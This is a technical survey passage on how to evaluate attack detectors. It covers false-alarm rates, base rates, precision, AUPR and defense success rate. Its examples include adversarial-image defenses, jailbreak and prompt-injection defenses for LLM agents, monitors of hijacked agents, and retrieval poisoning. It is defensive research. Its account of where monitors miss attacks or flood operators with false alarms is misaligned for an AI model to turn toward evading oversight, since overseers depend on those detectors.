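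Detection speed alone is also a poor measure, because a detector with a low enough threshold always raises an alarm quickly. For one fault, the fastest detector had an AUROC of 0.470, which is worse than chance. Delays are comparable only between detectors with similar false-alarm rates.

*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of security detectors for language models, applies one threshold to all its datasets. Among the thresholds that keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 1 percent, it uses the one with the best balance of precision and detection rate. It then calculates the threshold each dataset would have needed to reach the same false-alarm rate. If these thresholds differ widely, the common one is too strict for some datasets and too loose for others.

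The false-alarm rate should usually be low because most traffic is normal, so flagging even a small share of it can produce more false alarms than there are attacks. Škvára and colleagues report that antivirus vendors tolerate at most about one false alarm per 10,000 harmless files. *Gate AI* chose 1 percent because operators say that users start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate. False alarms add up over an AI agent's task. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of the tool outputs the task needed, so PIGuard, which flagged 29.5 percent of harmless outputs, would have blocked 59.8 percent of tasks.

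A result labeled "detection at 1 percent false alarms" can still overstate a detector's performance. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test and acknowledges that this favors the detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues set theirs on separate prompts, so their measured false-alarm rates differ from the target, ranging from 0.6 to 2.0 percent for MTK, depending on the chatbot. They report these measured rates, which lets readers see whether a high detection rate came with extra false alarms.

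A test with 500 harmless prompts is also too small to check the strictest targets. At the antivirus rate, the expected number of false alarms in the test is 0.05, so a detector could raise none there and still raise far more in use than its users would accept.

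## What do the scores mean when deceptive inputs are rare?

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are deceptive. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are deceptive. When the base rate is low, most flagged inputs can be normal even if the detector ranks inputs well. The bell-curve detector from the earlier examples has an AUROC of 0.91, and at a threshold of 1.645 it flags 75.1 percent of deceptive inputs and 5 percent of normal ones. If 1 percent of inputs are deceptive, only about 13 percent of the inputs it flags are deceptive.

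### From two rates to precision

Suppose the system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are deceptive. The detector catches 75 of those and also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 normal inputs, which is 495. Of its 570 alerts, 75, or 13 percent, are for deceptive inputs.

For a base rate *π*, a detection rate *D* and a false-alarm rate *F*, the same calculation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi) F}$$

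Comparing true alerts with false ones separates the detector from the traffic:

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{D}{F}$$

At a threshold of 1.645, *D*/*F* is about 15. With one deceptive input for every 99 normal ones, the detector raises about 15 true alerts for every 99 false ones.

For half the alerts to be true, *F* has to equal *D* × *π*/(1 − *π*). At a base rate of 1 percent, the false-alarm rate can be only 1/99 of the detection rate. A higher threshold achieves this, but the detector then misses more:

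| Base rate | Precision at threshold 1.645 | False-alarm rate at which half the alerts are true | Detection rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 8.8% | 80% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.60% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.043% | 43% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.003% | 31% |

This detector performs fairly well when deceptive inputs are rare because some of them have very high scores. Detector B from the discussion of crossing curves has the same AUROC, but its scores for deceptive inputs are less spread out. At a base rate of 1 percent, it catches only 14 percent of deceptive inputs when its threshold is set so that half its alerts are true.

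### Two intrusions a day

The argument comes from research on computer break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If every ten records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions.

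A detector that caught both intrusions and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day, so two thirds of its alerts would be true. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day and its precision would be 2 percent. The detection rate affects precision much less. Lowering it from 100 to 70 percent, with the false-alarm rate at 1 in 100,000, reduces precision only from 67 to 58 percent.

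A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though a few came close to the target. Axelsson assumed the base rate rather than measuring it, and acknowledged that nobody had tested how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. He based his limit of one false alarm for every true one on studies of people who run power stations and factories. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures. With ten times as many intrusions and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would still be about 17 percent.

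### Why the usual metrics miss the problem

AUROC, FPR95 and detection error with equal weights don't depend on the base rate, so they can't show whether most alerts are false.

A large improvement in FPR95 may raise precision only slightly when OOD inputs are rare. ODIN's headline result is a cut in the miss rate from 34.7 to 4.3 percent. If 1 percent of the images were OOD, that cut would raise precision only from 12 to 16 percent. Even a detector that missed no OOD images would have a precision of just 17 percent, because FPR95 fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

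Liang and colleagues define detection error with equal weights and state that this assumes a balanced test set. For the bell-curve detector, equal-weight error is lowest at a threshold of 1.42. At a 1 percent base rate, precision there is about 9 percent, worse than the 13 percent at a threshold of 1.645.

### The precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is the detection rate when deceptive inputs are the positive class. The area under the curve is called AUPR. One common way to calculate it is to rank the inputs from most to least suspicious, compute the precision at each deceptive input, and average those values.

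For the ten scores used earlier to draw a ROC curve, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/8, so AUPR is 0.835. If we again replace each normal input with 100 copies, the precisions become 1/1, 2/2, 3/103, 4/104 and 5/305, and AUPR falls to 0.42. AUROC is 0.80 in both cases.

Joining distant points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines can inflate the area under it. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, give an example with 433 positive and 56,164 negative cases, where a model finds 2 percent of the positives without any false positives and ranks the rest at random. The correct area is 0.031, but straight lines give 0.50.

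Davis and Goadrich also proved that if one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve does too. When the ROC curves cross, AUROC and AUPR can rank the detectors differently. In an example with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases, one model has the lower AUROC, 0.813 against 0.875, but the higher AUPR, 0.514 against 0.038. That model ranks more than half of the positive cases near the top and the rest badly.

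The two bell-curve detectors have equal AUROCs, and on a balanced test their AUPRs are also close:

| | AUROC | AUPR, half the inputs deceptive | AUPR, 1% deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A (wide spread) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Detector B (narrow spread) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

So a paper can report AUPR and still hide the problem, if its test set is balanced.

### AUPR-In and AUPR-Out

Papers on OOD detection often report two areas under precision-recall curves. AUPR-Out treats OOD inputs as positive, so its precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. AUPR-In treats normal inputs as positive and ranks inputs from least to most suspicious, so its precision is the share of accepted inputs that are normal.

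For the ten scores, AUPR-Out and AUPR-In both happen to be 0.835. With 100 copies of each normal input, AUPR-Out falls to 0.42 and AUPR-In rises to 0.998. AUPR-In is high because when nearly all inputs are normal, nearly all accepted inputs are normal too, even if the detector is poor. A high AUPR-In is therefore weak evidence that a detector catches rare attacks.

The two areas can also differ on a balanced test, because they emphasize opposite ends of the ranking. For the softmax detector on Gaussian noise, with a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Liang and colleagues report an AUPR-In of 90.2 percent and an AUPR-Out of 70.9 percent. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, this detector catches only 0.8 percent of noise images. The images it ranks as most suspicious are almost all normal, which lowers AUPR-Out. AUPR-In stays high because few noise images are among those ranked least suspicious.

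### Different mixes, different areas

An AUPR is hard to interpret without the base rate of the test set. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a detector with random scores has an AUPR equal to the share of positive cases. An AUPR of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a balanced test set, but it would be impressive on one with 1 percent positives.

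Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore list this baseline next to each area. Two of their tests, one on photographs and one on news stories, have the same AUROC:

| Normal data / OOD data | AUROC | Share of OOD inputs | AUPR-Out | AUPR-In |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SUN (scenes) | 95% | 67% | 97% | 89% |
| Reuters, 40 subjects / 12 other subjects | 95% | 7.2% | 60% | 100% |

The news detector has a much lower AUPR-Out, but the difference in mix alone could explain roughly two thirds of the gap. A detector whose scores form two equally wide bell curves, with an AUROC of 95 percent, would have an AUPR-Out of about 97 percent at the first mix and 72 percent at the second.

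Even the worst possible ranking, with every negative case above every positive one, has an AUPR above zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that this minimum depends only on the share of positive cases:

$$\text{AUPR}_{\min} = 1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

The lowest possible AUPR is 0.005 when 1 percent of cases are positive and 0.31 when half are. Discarding normal inputs to balance such a test set would thus raise the minimum by about 0.3 with the same detector. Boyd and colleagues suggest rescaling AUPR so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1, especially before averaging over several datasets. They say this reduces the effect of the proportion of positive cases but doesn't remove it.

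### Is AUPR better when attacks are rare?

Many researchers prefer AUPR to AUROC whenever positive cases are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason. They rewrite both areas as averages over the scores *t* of deceptive inputs:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \text{mean}\left[F(t)\right], \qquad \text{AUPR} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\text{mean}\left[\frac{F(t)}{A(t)}\right]$$

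Here *F*(*t*) is the false-alarm rate at threshold *t*, and *A*(*t*) is the share of all inputs that the detector flags at that threshold. AUPR divides by *A*(*t*), which is small at high thresholds, so false alarms near the top of the ranking lower AUPR more than those lower down.

Among the ten scores, swapping the deceptive input at 0.55 with the normal one at 0.60 raises AUROC by 0.04, and so does swapping the deceptive input at 0.08 with the normal one at 0.10. AUPR rises by 0.05 for the first swap but only 0.018 for the second. This difference appears on a balanced test, so it isn't a correction for rarity.

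McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPR when false positives are harmful and only the top of the ranking matters, and AUROC when misses are harmful or nobody knows how the model will be used. They also warn that AUPR can favor groups in which positive cases are more common. In one simulation, 5 percent of cases were positive in one group and 1 percent in the other, and repeatedly selecting changes by AUPR made the ranking worse in the second group. On real data, results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positive cases, and the bias grew as the rates moved apart. A company that used AUPR to choose among versions of an attack detector might likewise improve it mainly on the kinds of traffic where attacks are already common.

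They found 424 papers that claim AUPR is better for rare positives, and 167 of these cite no source for the claim. The most common citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommend looking at the precision-recall curve but do not claim that its area is the better metric.

The objection is mathematically correct, but rarity still matters indirectly. Unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm, a low base rate raises the best threshold, which makes the top of the ranking matter most. Many attack detectors therefore meet the conditions under which McDermott and colleagues would themselves choose AUPR, though a detector whose misses could be catastrophic may not.

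### Precision at a stated base rate

A test set doesn't need a realistic mix for its results to give a realistic precision. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, measure the two rates on whatever data are available and calculate precision for a chosen base rate *π*<sub>0</sub>:

$$\text{precision at } \pi_0 = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\cdot\dfrac{F}{D}}$$

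This is the earlier formula with *π*<sub>0</sub> in place of the test set's base rate. Applying it at every threshold gives an AUPR for that base rate. On credit card data with 0.17 percent fraud, the results closely matched the average of 1,000 random subsamples with the chosen mix.

The choice of base rate *π*<sub>0</sub> can change which model ranks first. On four datasets where fewer than 1 percent of cases were positive, AUPR calculated for a base rate of 50 percent gave model rankings closer to those from AUROC than to those from the original AUPR. Siblini and colleagues therefore advise choosing a realistic value, or the lowest plausible one to prepare for the worst case.

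The method assumes that only the mix of classes changes, not the scores within each class. If real users' prompts trigger more false alarms than the test prompts did, as happened with the jailbreak detectors, the calculated precision will be too high.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

Recent research on AI agents still mostly uses test sets with a high share of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that search the record of an agent's actions for signs that planted instructions have hijacked it. In test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16.5 to 86.3 percent of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share.

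Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, and calculated their precision at a 2 percent attack rate. They set the thresholds of the three trained detectors below to catch 80 percent of the attacks in the training data. The fourth detector, AlignmentCheck, is a published prompt for having a language model (here Llama 3.3) judge whether each action serves the user's request, and it uses its own alert rule.

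| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% attacks | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Behavior and tools used | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Neural network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |

The second detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. On the benchmark, where half the sessions are attacks, the same rates would give a precision of about 80 percent. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, precision would be 0.4 percent.

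A detector with a precision of 7.6 percent may still be useful. An analyst who picked sessions at random would read 50 on average to find one hijack, but would read about 13 if they read only the sessions this detector flags. Whether that is good enough depends on how long each session takes to check and how much harm a missed hijack does.

AUROC and AUPR rank some of these detectors differently. AlignmentCheck has a higher AUROC than the behavior-only detector but a lower AUPR at a 2 percent attack rate (0.089 against 0.152). But when Abbasi and colleagues set AlignmentCheck's threshold the same way as the others, its precision was higher than the behavior-only detector's (8.3 against 5.4 percent). AUPR averages precision over all detection rates, so the precision at a specific threshold is more useful to someone who has already chosen one.

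One detector, which reads the full text of each session, did much better. It caught 76.3 percent of attacks and flagged none of the 825 normal sessions. Its precision in this test was therefore 100 percent, but the result is also consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.4 percent, and precision could then be as low as 77 percent if 2 percent of sessions were attacks. The detector also benefited from differences in wording between AgentDrift's attacks and normal sessions, and it failed on a second benchmark.

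Precision also depends on which normal cases are in the test. AgentDrift contains ordinary harmless sessions and "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are more difficult to tell apart from attacks. The detector that uses behavior and tools flags 11.8 percent of the ordinary sessions and 38.7 percent of the hard ones. At a 2 percent attack rate, its precision changes as follows:

| Normal sessions in the test | Precision |
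|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard | 7.6% |
| Hard only | 3.9% |

The same detector also flags 21.8 percent of sessions in which an attack failed, and Abbasi and colleagues score these separately. A security team might well want to know about failed attacks, and would then count those alerts as true positives. Precision therefore depends on how failed attacks are counted, so stating the base rate is not enough to make two precision figures comparable.

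## What does defense success rate measure, and what does it leave out?

Defense success rate (DSR) is the share of deceptive inputs that a defense either repairs or flags. The metrics discussed so far apply to detectors, which only decide whether to flag an input. An ensemble defense can also replace a wrong label with the right one, and DSR counts this as a success. But DSR is calculated only on deceptive inputs, so false alarms on normal inputs don't lower it. It also counts a correct answer and a refusal to answer equally.

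Wei and colleagues define DSR as the sum of two rates. The prevention success rate (PSR) is the share of adversarial examples that the defended system labels correctly. The detection success rate (TSR) is the share that it doesn't label correctly but does flag.

$$\text{DSR} = \text{PSR} + \text{TSR}$$

Defense success rate (DSR) is one minus the share of adversarial examples that the defense neither labels correctly nor flags. Wei and Liu use the same definitions for XEnsemble and extend them to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

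### One horse through XEnsemble

XEnsemble handles a picture in four steps:

1. It makes several cleaned copies. For CIFAR-10, one copy goes through a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbors, one is rotated by 12 degrees, and one is smoothed by averaging similar patches. This should disturb an attacker's carefully placed noise but leave an ordinary picture recognizable.
2. It sends every copy to a team of models. Wei and Liu prefer teams whose members often disagree. Three copies and three models give nine predictions, or twelve if the models also see the original picture.
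3. It ranks the predictions by how far they are from the protected classifier's own prediction. The measure is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If the classifier gives "bird" 0.9 and "horse" 0.1, and another model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The maximum is 2.
4. If the predictions agree well enough, it outputs the label they support. Otherwise it flags the picture.

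Wei and Liu illustrate the last steps with the horse photograph from the first section but omit the cleaned copies. FGSM is an attack that changes the pixels in one step along the gradient, and BIM takes several smaller steps.

| | Horse altered by FGSM | Horse altered by BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Protected classifier | bird | bird |
| Model 1 | horse | bird |
| Model 3 | horse | deer |
| Model 4 | horse | frog |
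| Output of the defense | horse | flag |

The defense repairs the first picture and flags the second, and each counts as one success. A team of models 2, 4 and 5 fails on another version of the horse picture, altered by a Carlini-Wagner attack. Two of the three models classify it as "cat", so the defense outputs "cat".

### From 15 to 93 percent

To test the full system, Wei and Liu altered the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier had labeled correctly. The attackers knew the classifier but not the defense, and DSR falls sharply when they know both. For FGSM, the results were:

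| Defense | Correct label | Flagged | Wrong label | DSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | 85 | 15% |
| Team of models | 69 | 4 | 27 | 73% |
| Team of models and cleaned copies | 78 | 15 | 7 | 93% |

The unprotected classifier already has a DSR of 15 percent, because FGSM failed to fool it on 15 images. The "repaired" images counted in PSR therefore include some that needed no repair. Using the cleaned copies raises DSR by 20 points, but more than half of the gain comes from flagging more images. With only 100 images, a measured DSR of 93 percent is consistent with a true value between about 86 and 97 percent.

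### When PSR or TSR is zero

An OOD input has no correct label among the classifier's options, so Wei and Liu set PSR to zero. DSR then equals TSR, which is simply the detection rate. (Whether XEnsemble's detection rate is comparable with those of other OOD detectors is a separate question.)

TSR is zero for defenses that only repair. One example is adversarial training, which retrains the classifier on altered images. For defenses that only flag, such as MagNet and NIC, Wei and Liu set PSR to zero. Their results for FGSM on CIFAR-10 therefore put quite different achievements on one scale:

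| Defense | PSR | TSR | DSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 64% | 0% | 64% |
| MagNet | 0% | 92% | 92% |
| XEnsemble | 78% | 15% | 93% |
| NIC | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Setting PSR to zero for these detectors doesn't quite fit the definition, because the system still gives a correct answer when a detector lets through an altered image that the classifier labels correctly. Wei and Liu list a DSR of 13.3 percent for another detector, feature squeezing, which is lower than the 15 percent for no defense at all. By the definition, this is impossible on the same images, because each of the 15 images the classifier gets right would either stay right or be flagged. MagNet's 92 percent may be slightly too low for the same reason.

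### A correct answer and a refusal count the same

NIC has a higher DSR than XEnsemble on these images, but it flags every image instead of labeling it. Which is better depends on how bad a flag is compared with a wrong label. Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and a flag, which might mean sending the image to a person, carries a penalty of *c*. The average penalty per attacked image is 0.07 + 0.15*c* for XEnsemble and *c* for NIC. XEnsemble has the lower penalty whenever *c* is above 0.07/0.85, or about 0.08. Ranking the two by DSR amounts to setting *c* to zero.

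Wei and Liu report PSR and TSR separately for their own system, but only DSR when they compare it with other defenses.

A more extreme case appears in the work of Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They tested denoisers, networks trained to remove noise from an image before it reaches the classifier, on handwritten digits. Against one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the results were:

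| Defense | PSR | TSR | DSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First denoiser alone | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Second denoiser alone | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Both, with a flag if they lead to different labels | 2% | 97% | 99% |

Adding the second denoiser turns almost every correct answer into a flag, but DSR stays at 99 percent.

Chow and colleagues also report the share of adversarial examples that the defense flagged although it could have repaired them, which is 62 percent for the pair of denoisers. TSR is defined to include only examples that the defense could not repair. But 2, 97 and 62 percent add up to far more than 100, so TSR must also include many of the repairable examples. In practice, TSR seems to be the share of all adversarial examples that the defense flags.

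### A defense that flags everything

If a defense flags every input, PSR is 0 and both TSR and DSR are 100 percent. The defense also makes the classifier useless, but DSR can't show this because it includes only deceptive inputs. A detection rate has the same weakness, so the earlier metrics pair it with a false-alarm rate.

Wei and colleagues tested a case close to this one on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They compared the classifier's predictions on an image and on three cleaned copies. One version of the defense tried to repair the label, and two others flagged the image if the L1 distance exceeded a fixed threshold. They also measured what they call BFP, the share of correctly classified normal images that the defense flags.

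| Rule | PSR | TSR | DSR | BFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the label, or flag | 72.7% | 10.8% | 83.5% | 3% |
| Flag if the distance exceeds 1.5 | 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 10% |
| Flag if the distance exceeds 0.5 | 0% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 59% |

The last rule has the best DSR by 12 points, but it flags 59 percent of the normal images that the classifier gets right. The classifier is right on 69.5 percent of normal images, so with this rule at most about 28 percent would still get a correct answer. Wei and colleagues point out this drawback, and reporting BFP next to DSR makes it visible.

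BFP is narrower than the false-alarm rate because it leaves out flagged normal images that the classifier would have mislabeled anyway. Chow and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 6.56 percent and a BFP of 3.69 percent for their pair of denoisers on CIFAR-10. BFP is a reasonable measure of lost correct answers, since flagging a mislabeled image prevents an error, but somebody still has to review every flagged image.

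### Flagged normal images as successes

Wei and Liu's tables also contain "no attack" rows, where every image is normal. These rows have the same three measures as the others, so the total again adds flagged images to correctly labeled ones. Chow and colleagues explain that on normal images PSR is the accuracy and TSR is the false-alarm rate. The total therefore counts each false alarm as a success, and a defense that flagged every normal image would score 100 percent here too.

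Separating the figures changes the results considerably. The table shows the most diverse team for each dataset:

| Normal images | Defense | Correct label | Flagged | Wrong label | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | none | 69.5% | 0% | 30.5% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet | models | 67.0% | 13.5% | 19.5% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet | models and cleaned copies | 71.5% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 90.0% |
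| CIFAR-10 | none | 94.84% | 0% | 5.16% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | models | 94.12% | 1.92% | 3.96% | 96.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | models and cleaned copies | 88.84% | 5.62% | 5.54% | 94.46% |

(Two figures in the paper need correcting. The 90.0 percent should be 89.0 if its parts are right. In the last row, the paper repeats the total where the flagged share should be, so the 5.62 percent here comes from subtraction.)

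XEnsemble's three model teams for ImageNet label 67, 69 and 67 percent of normal images correctly, slightly below the unprotected classifier's 69.5 percent. Wei and Liu state that all three teams are more accurate on these images than the unprotected classifier, but the figures they give are the totals of 77, 75.5 and 80.5 percent. They also write that XEnsemble can improve the classifier's accuracy when there is no attack. Of the six versions tested on ImageNet, only the one with a PSR of 71.5 percent does so, and none of the six does on CIFAR-10.

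These ImageNet differences are small. All the rates for normal images are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test used only 200 images. If so, the gap between 67 and 69.5 percent is five images.

XEnsemble has a real benefit on ImageNet. The team of models reduces wrong labels from 30.5 to 19.5 percent, but it also reduces correct labels by 2.5 points and has a false-alarm rate of 13.5 percent. When it gives an answer, it is right 77 percent of the time. That could be a good tradeoff, but it isn't higher accuracy in the usual sense.

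The version with cleaned copies, which has a DSR of 93 percent against FGSM, has no such benefit on CIFAR-10. It labels 6 percent fewer normal images correctly than the unprotected classifier, mislabels slightly more, and flags 5.6 percent. Its reported total of 94.46 percent makes the drop in correct labels look like only 0.4 points.

However, an ensemble can improve accuracy. Chow and colleagues combined denoisers with ten models and correctly labeled 96.31 percent of normal CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.84 percent for a single classifier of the same kind. The 96.31 percent is a PSR and doesn't count flagged images.

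### DSR and attack success rate

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. DSR is one minus ASR if three conditions hold:

- The attacker's goal is any wrong label.
- A flag counts as a failed attack.
- Both rates cover the same inputs.

FGSM meets the first condition. It gets a wrong label past XEnsemble on 7 of 100 images, so its attack success rate is 7 percent and XEnsemble's defense success rate is 93 percent.

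Other attacks aim for a specific label, and they can miss it but still cause an error. Wei and colleagues tested a version of BIM that targets the label the classifier scores as least likely. On the unprotected ImageNet classifier, it produced the target label for 53 percent of images and any wrong label, including the target, for 79 percent. One minus ASR is 47 percent, but only 21 percent of the images got the correct label. The other 26 percent got a wrong label other than the target, and DSR counts those as failures of the defense.

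The measured rate also depends on which inputs are included. For language models that perform classification tasks, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates ASR only on inputs that the model first labeled correctly, so that the model's ordinary errors don't count as successful attacks. Wei and Liu exclude these errors too, by attacking only images that the classifier labeled correctly.

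### "Defense success rate" for language models

Recent research on language models uses "defense success rate" (DSR) for several quantities. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) defines it as one minus the attack success rate (ASR) and evaluates Argus, a defense that stops AI agents from carrying out instructions planted by an attacker. A run counts as defended if the harmful result is absent, even when the agent ignored the instruction on its own and Argus did nothing. If Argus raises an alert after the harm has happened, the attack counts as successful. Late alerts matter less for an image classifier, because it can usually wait for the check before giving an answer.

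*TERM* (2026) evaluates a jailbreak defense and defines DSR as the share of adversarial prompts for which the response blocks the harmful objective, as judged by another language model. A refusal is normally the right answer to such prompts, so there is no need to separate repairs from flags. The difference matters for a hijacked agent because the user has a legitimate task that the agent should finish. The evaluation of Argus therefore also reports the share of runs in which the agent completes that task.

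Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks, use a different formula:

$$\text{DSR} = \frac{\text{ASR without defense} - \text{ASR with defense}}{\text{ASR without defense}}$$

For XEnsemble and FGSM this gives (85 − 7)/85, or 92 percent, almost the same as before. The two formulas give very different results when the attack is weak. If a defense cuts ASR from 10 to 5 percent, one minus ASR is 95 percent, but the relative reduction is 50 percent. If the defense does nothing against the same attack, the values are 90 percent and 0.

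A defense can also make attacks succeed more often. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that a paraphrasing defense raised ASR on Mistral-7B. The relative formula would give this defense a negative DSR. One minus ASR would still be positive, so readers would need the undefended ASR to notice the harm.

DSR also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that calculating ASR differently can make comparisons unfair. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success and the attacker makes 20 attempts per harmful request. If ASR is averaged over attempts, it is 5 percent and DSR is 95 percent. If one success is enough to count the request as jailbroken, ASR is about 64 percent and DSR is about 36 percent.

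For jailbreaks, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* defines ASR as one minus the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. A model could therefore get a perfect score by refusing every request, harmful or not, just as a detector can by flagging every input. Xu and colleagues warn that a defense can also score well by always giving safe-looking but uninformative answers. *TERM* reports how often the model fails to give useful answers to harmless but sensitive prompts, and the evaluation of Argus reports false alarms on harmless runs. Either figure would be high for a defense that blocks everything.

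### Attacks prevented and attacks introduced

Some language models answer questions using passages retrieved from a collection of documents, and an attacker can plant false passages in that collection. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested defenses against this attack by recording four answers to each question, with and without the planted passages and with and without the defense.

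In one test with 100 questions, 60 responses contained the attacker's false answer when there was no defense. TrustRAG, a defense that filters suspicious passages, removed the false answer from 20 of these responses. But the false answer appeared in 20 other responses that had been free of it, so the total was still 60. The apparent success of TrustRAG depends on the formula:

| Measure | Value for TrustRAG |
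|---|---|
| Share of previously successful attacks that it prevents | 33% |
| One minus ASR | 40%, the same as without a defense |
| Relative reduction in ASR | 0% |

Dahal and Xiong's criticism applies mainly to the first measure. The other two include attacks that the defense introduces, but they don't show that the answers to 40 questions changed.

TrustRAG was also better than these figures suggest. The test counted any response that contained the false answer as a successful attack, even if the response rejected that answer. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 pairs of responses in which the result changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 attacks that TrustRAG seemed to prevent, but only 6 of the 20 that it seemed to introduce. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it.

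Dahal and Xiong then had another language model judge whether each response endorsed the false answer. By that standard, TrustRAG cut successful attacks from 35 to 11, although roughly ten judgments in each case were uncertain. On a second set of questions, which defense did better depended on the scoring rule. TrustRAG had more responses containing the false answer than KeywordAgg, a competing defense (46 against 42), but fewer that endorsed it (7 against 20). Both defenses were adapted versions, so the originals might perform differently.

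A defense can reduce endorsements without producing more correct answers, since a vague response also endorses nothing. On 200 ordinary questions with no planted passages, the judge could not classify 147 of TrustRAG's answers as correct or incorrect, compared with 80 without a defense. Dahal and Xiong therefore leave open whether TrustRAG keeps the system useful when nobody is attacking it.

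## Can ensemble defenses and threshold detectors be compared on the same metrics?

We can compare an ensemble defense with a threshold detector if we know the false-alarm and miss rates of both. But a threshold detector can run at any false-alarm rate, whereas an ensemble that votes usually has only one or a few. Wei and Liu's comparison of XEnsemble with out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors is flawed because the detection errors they list for XEnsemble on TinyImageNet, 0.1 to 0.2 percent, leave out its false alarms. Including them raises the errors to between 1 and 3 percent.

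### One point against a curve

An ensemble with a fixed voting rule gives a single point on a ROC plot instead of a curve. When FPR95 is defined as a miss rate, it must be measured at a setting that flags 5 percent of normal inputs, and a fixed voting rule may not have such a setting. Wei and Liu therefore say that XEnsemble has no FPR95.

Instead, they compare XEnsemble's defense success rate, which for OOD inputs is just the detection rate, with one minus FPR95 for the other methods. These are their results with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet as the OOD data:

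| Method | Detection rate | Detection error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82.0% | 22.5% | 0.941 |
| ODIN, best of three settings | 93.8% | 5.6% | 0.985 |
| Mahalanobis | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0.988 |
| Leave-out | 97.4% | 3.8% | 0.993 |
| XEnsemble, random team | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.999 |
| XEnsemble, all five models | 99.8% | 0.1% | about 1 |
| XEnsemble, most diverse team | 99.8% | 0.1% | about 1 |

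The Mahalanobis detector flags images whose internal features lie far from those of every known class. Leave-out is an ensemble, but it has an FPR95 because it gives each image a graded score. Voting, rather than the use of several models, makes some ensemble defenses hard to compare with threshold detectors.

The comparison in the first column is reasonable as long as readers know that the other methods have a 5 percent false alarm rate, while XEnsemble's rate depends on its vote. The second column has a more serious problem.

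### The missing false alarms

Wei and Liu define detection error as the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. But in all twelve of their OOD results for XEnsemble, the error is half the miss rate, up to rounding. For example, the random team misses 0.4 percent of TinyImageNet images and has a listed error of 0.2 percent. XEnsemble's errors therefore include nothing for false alarms, whereas the threshold detectors' errors include 2.5 percentage points for them.

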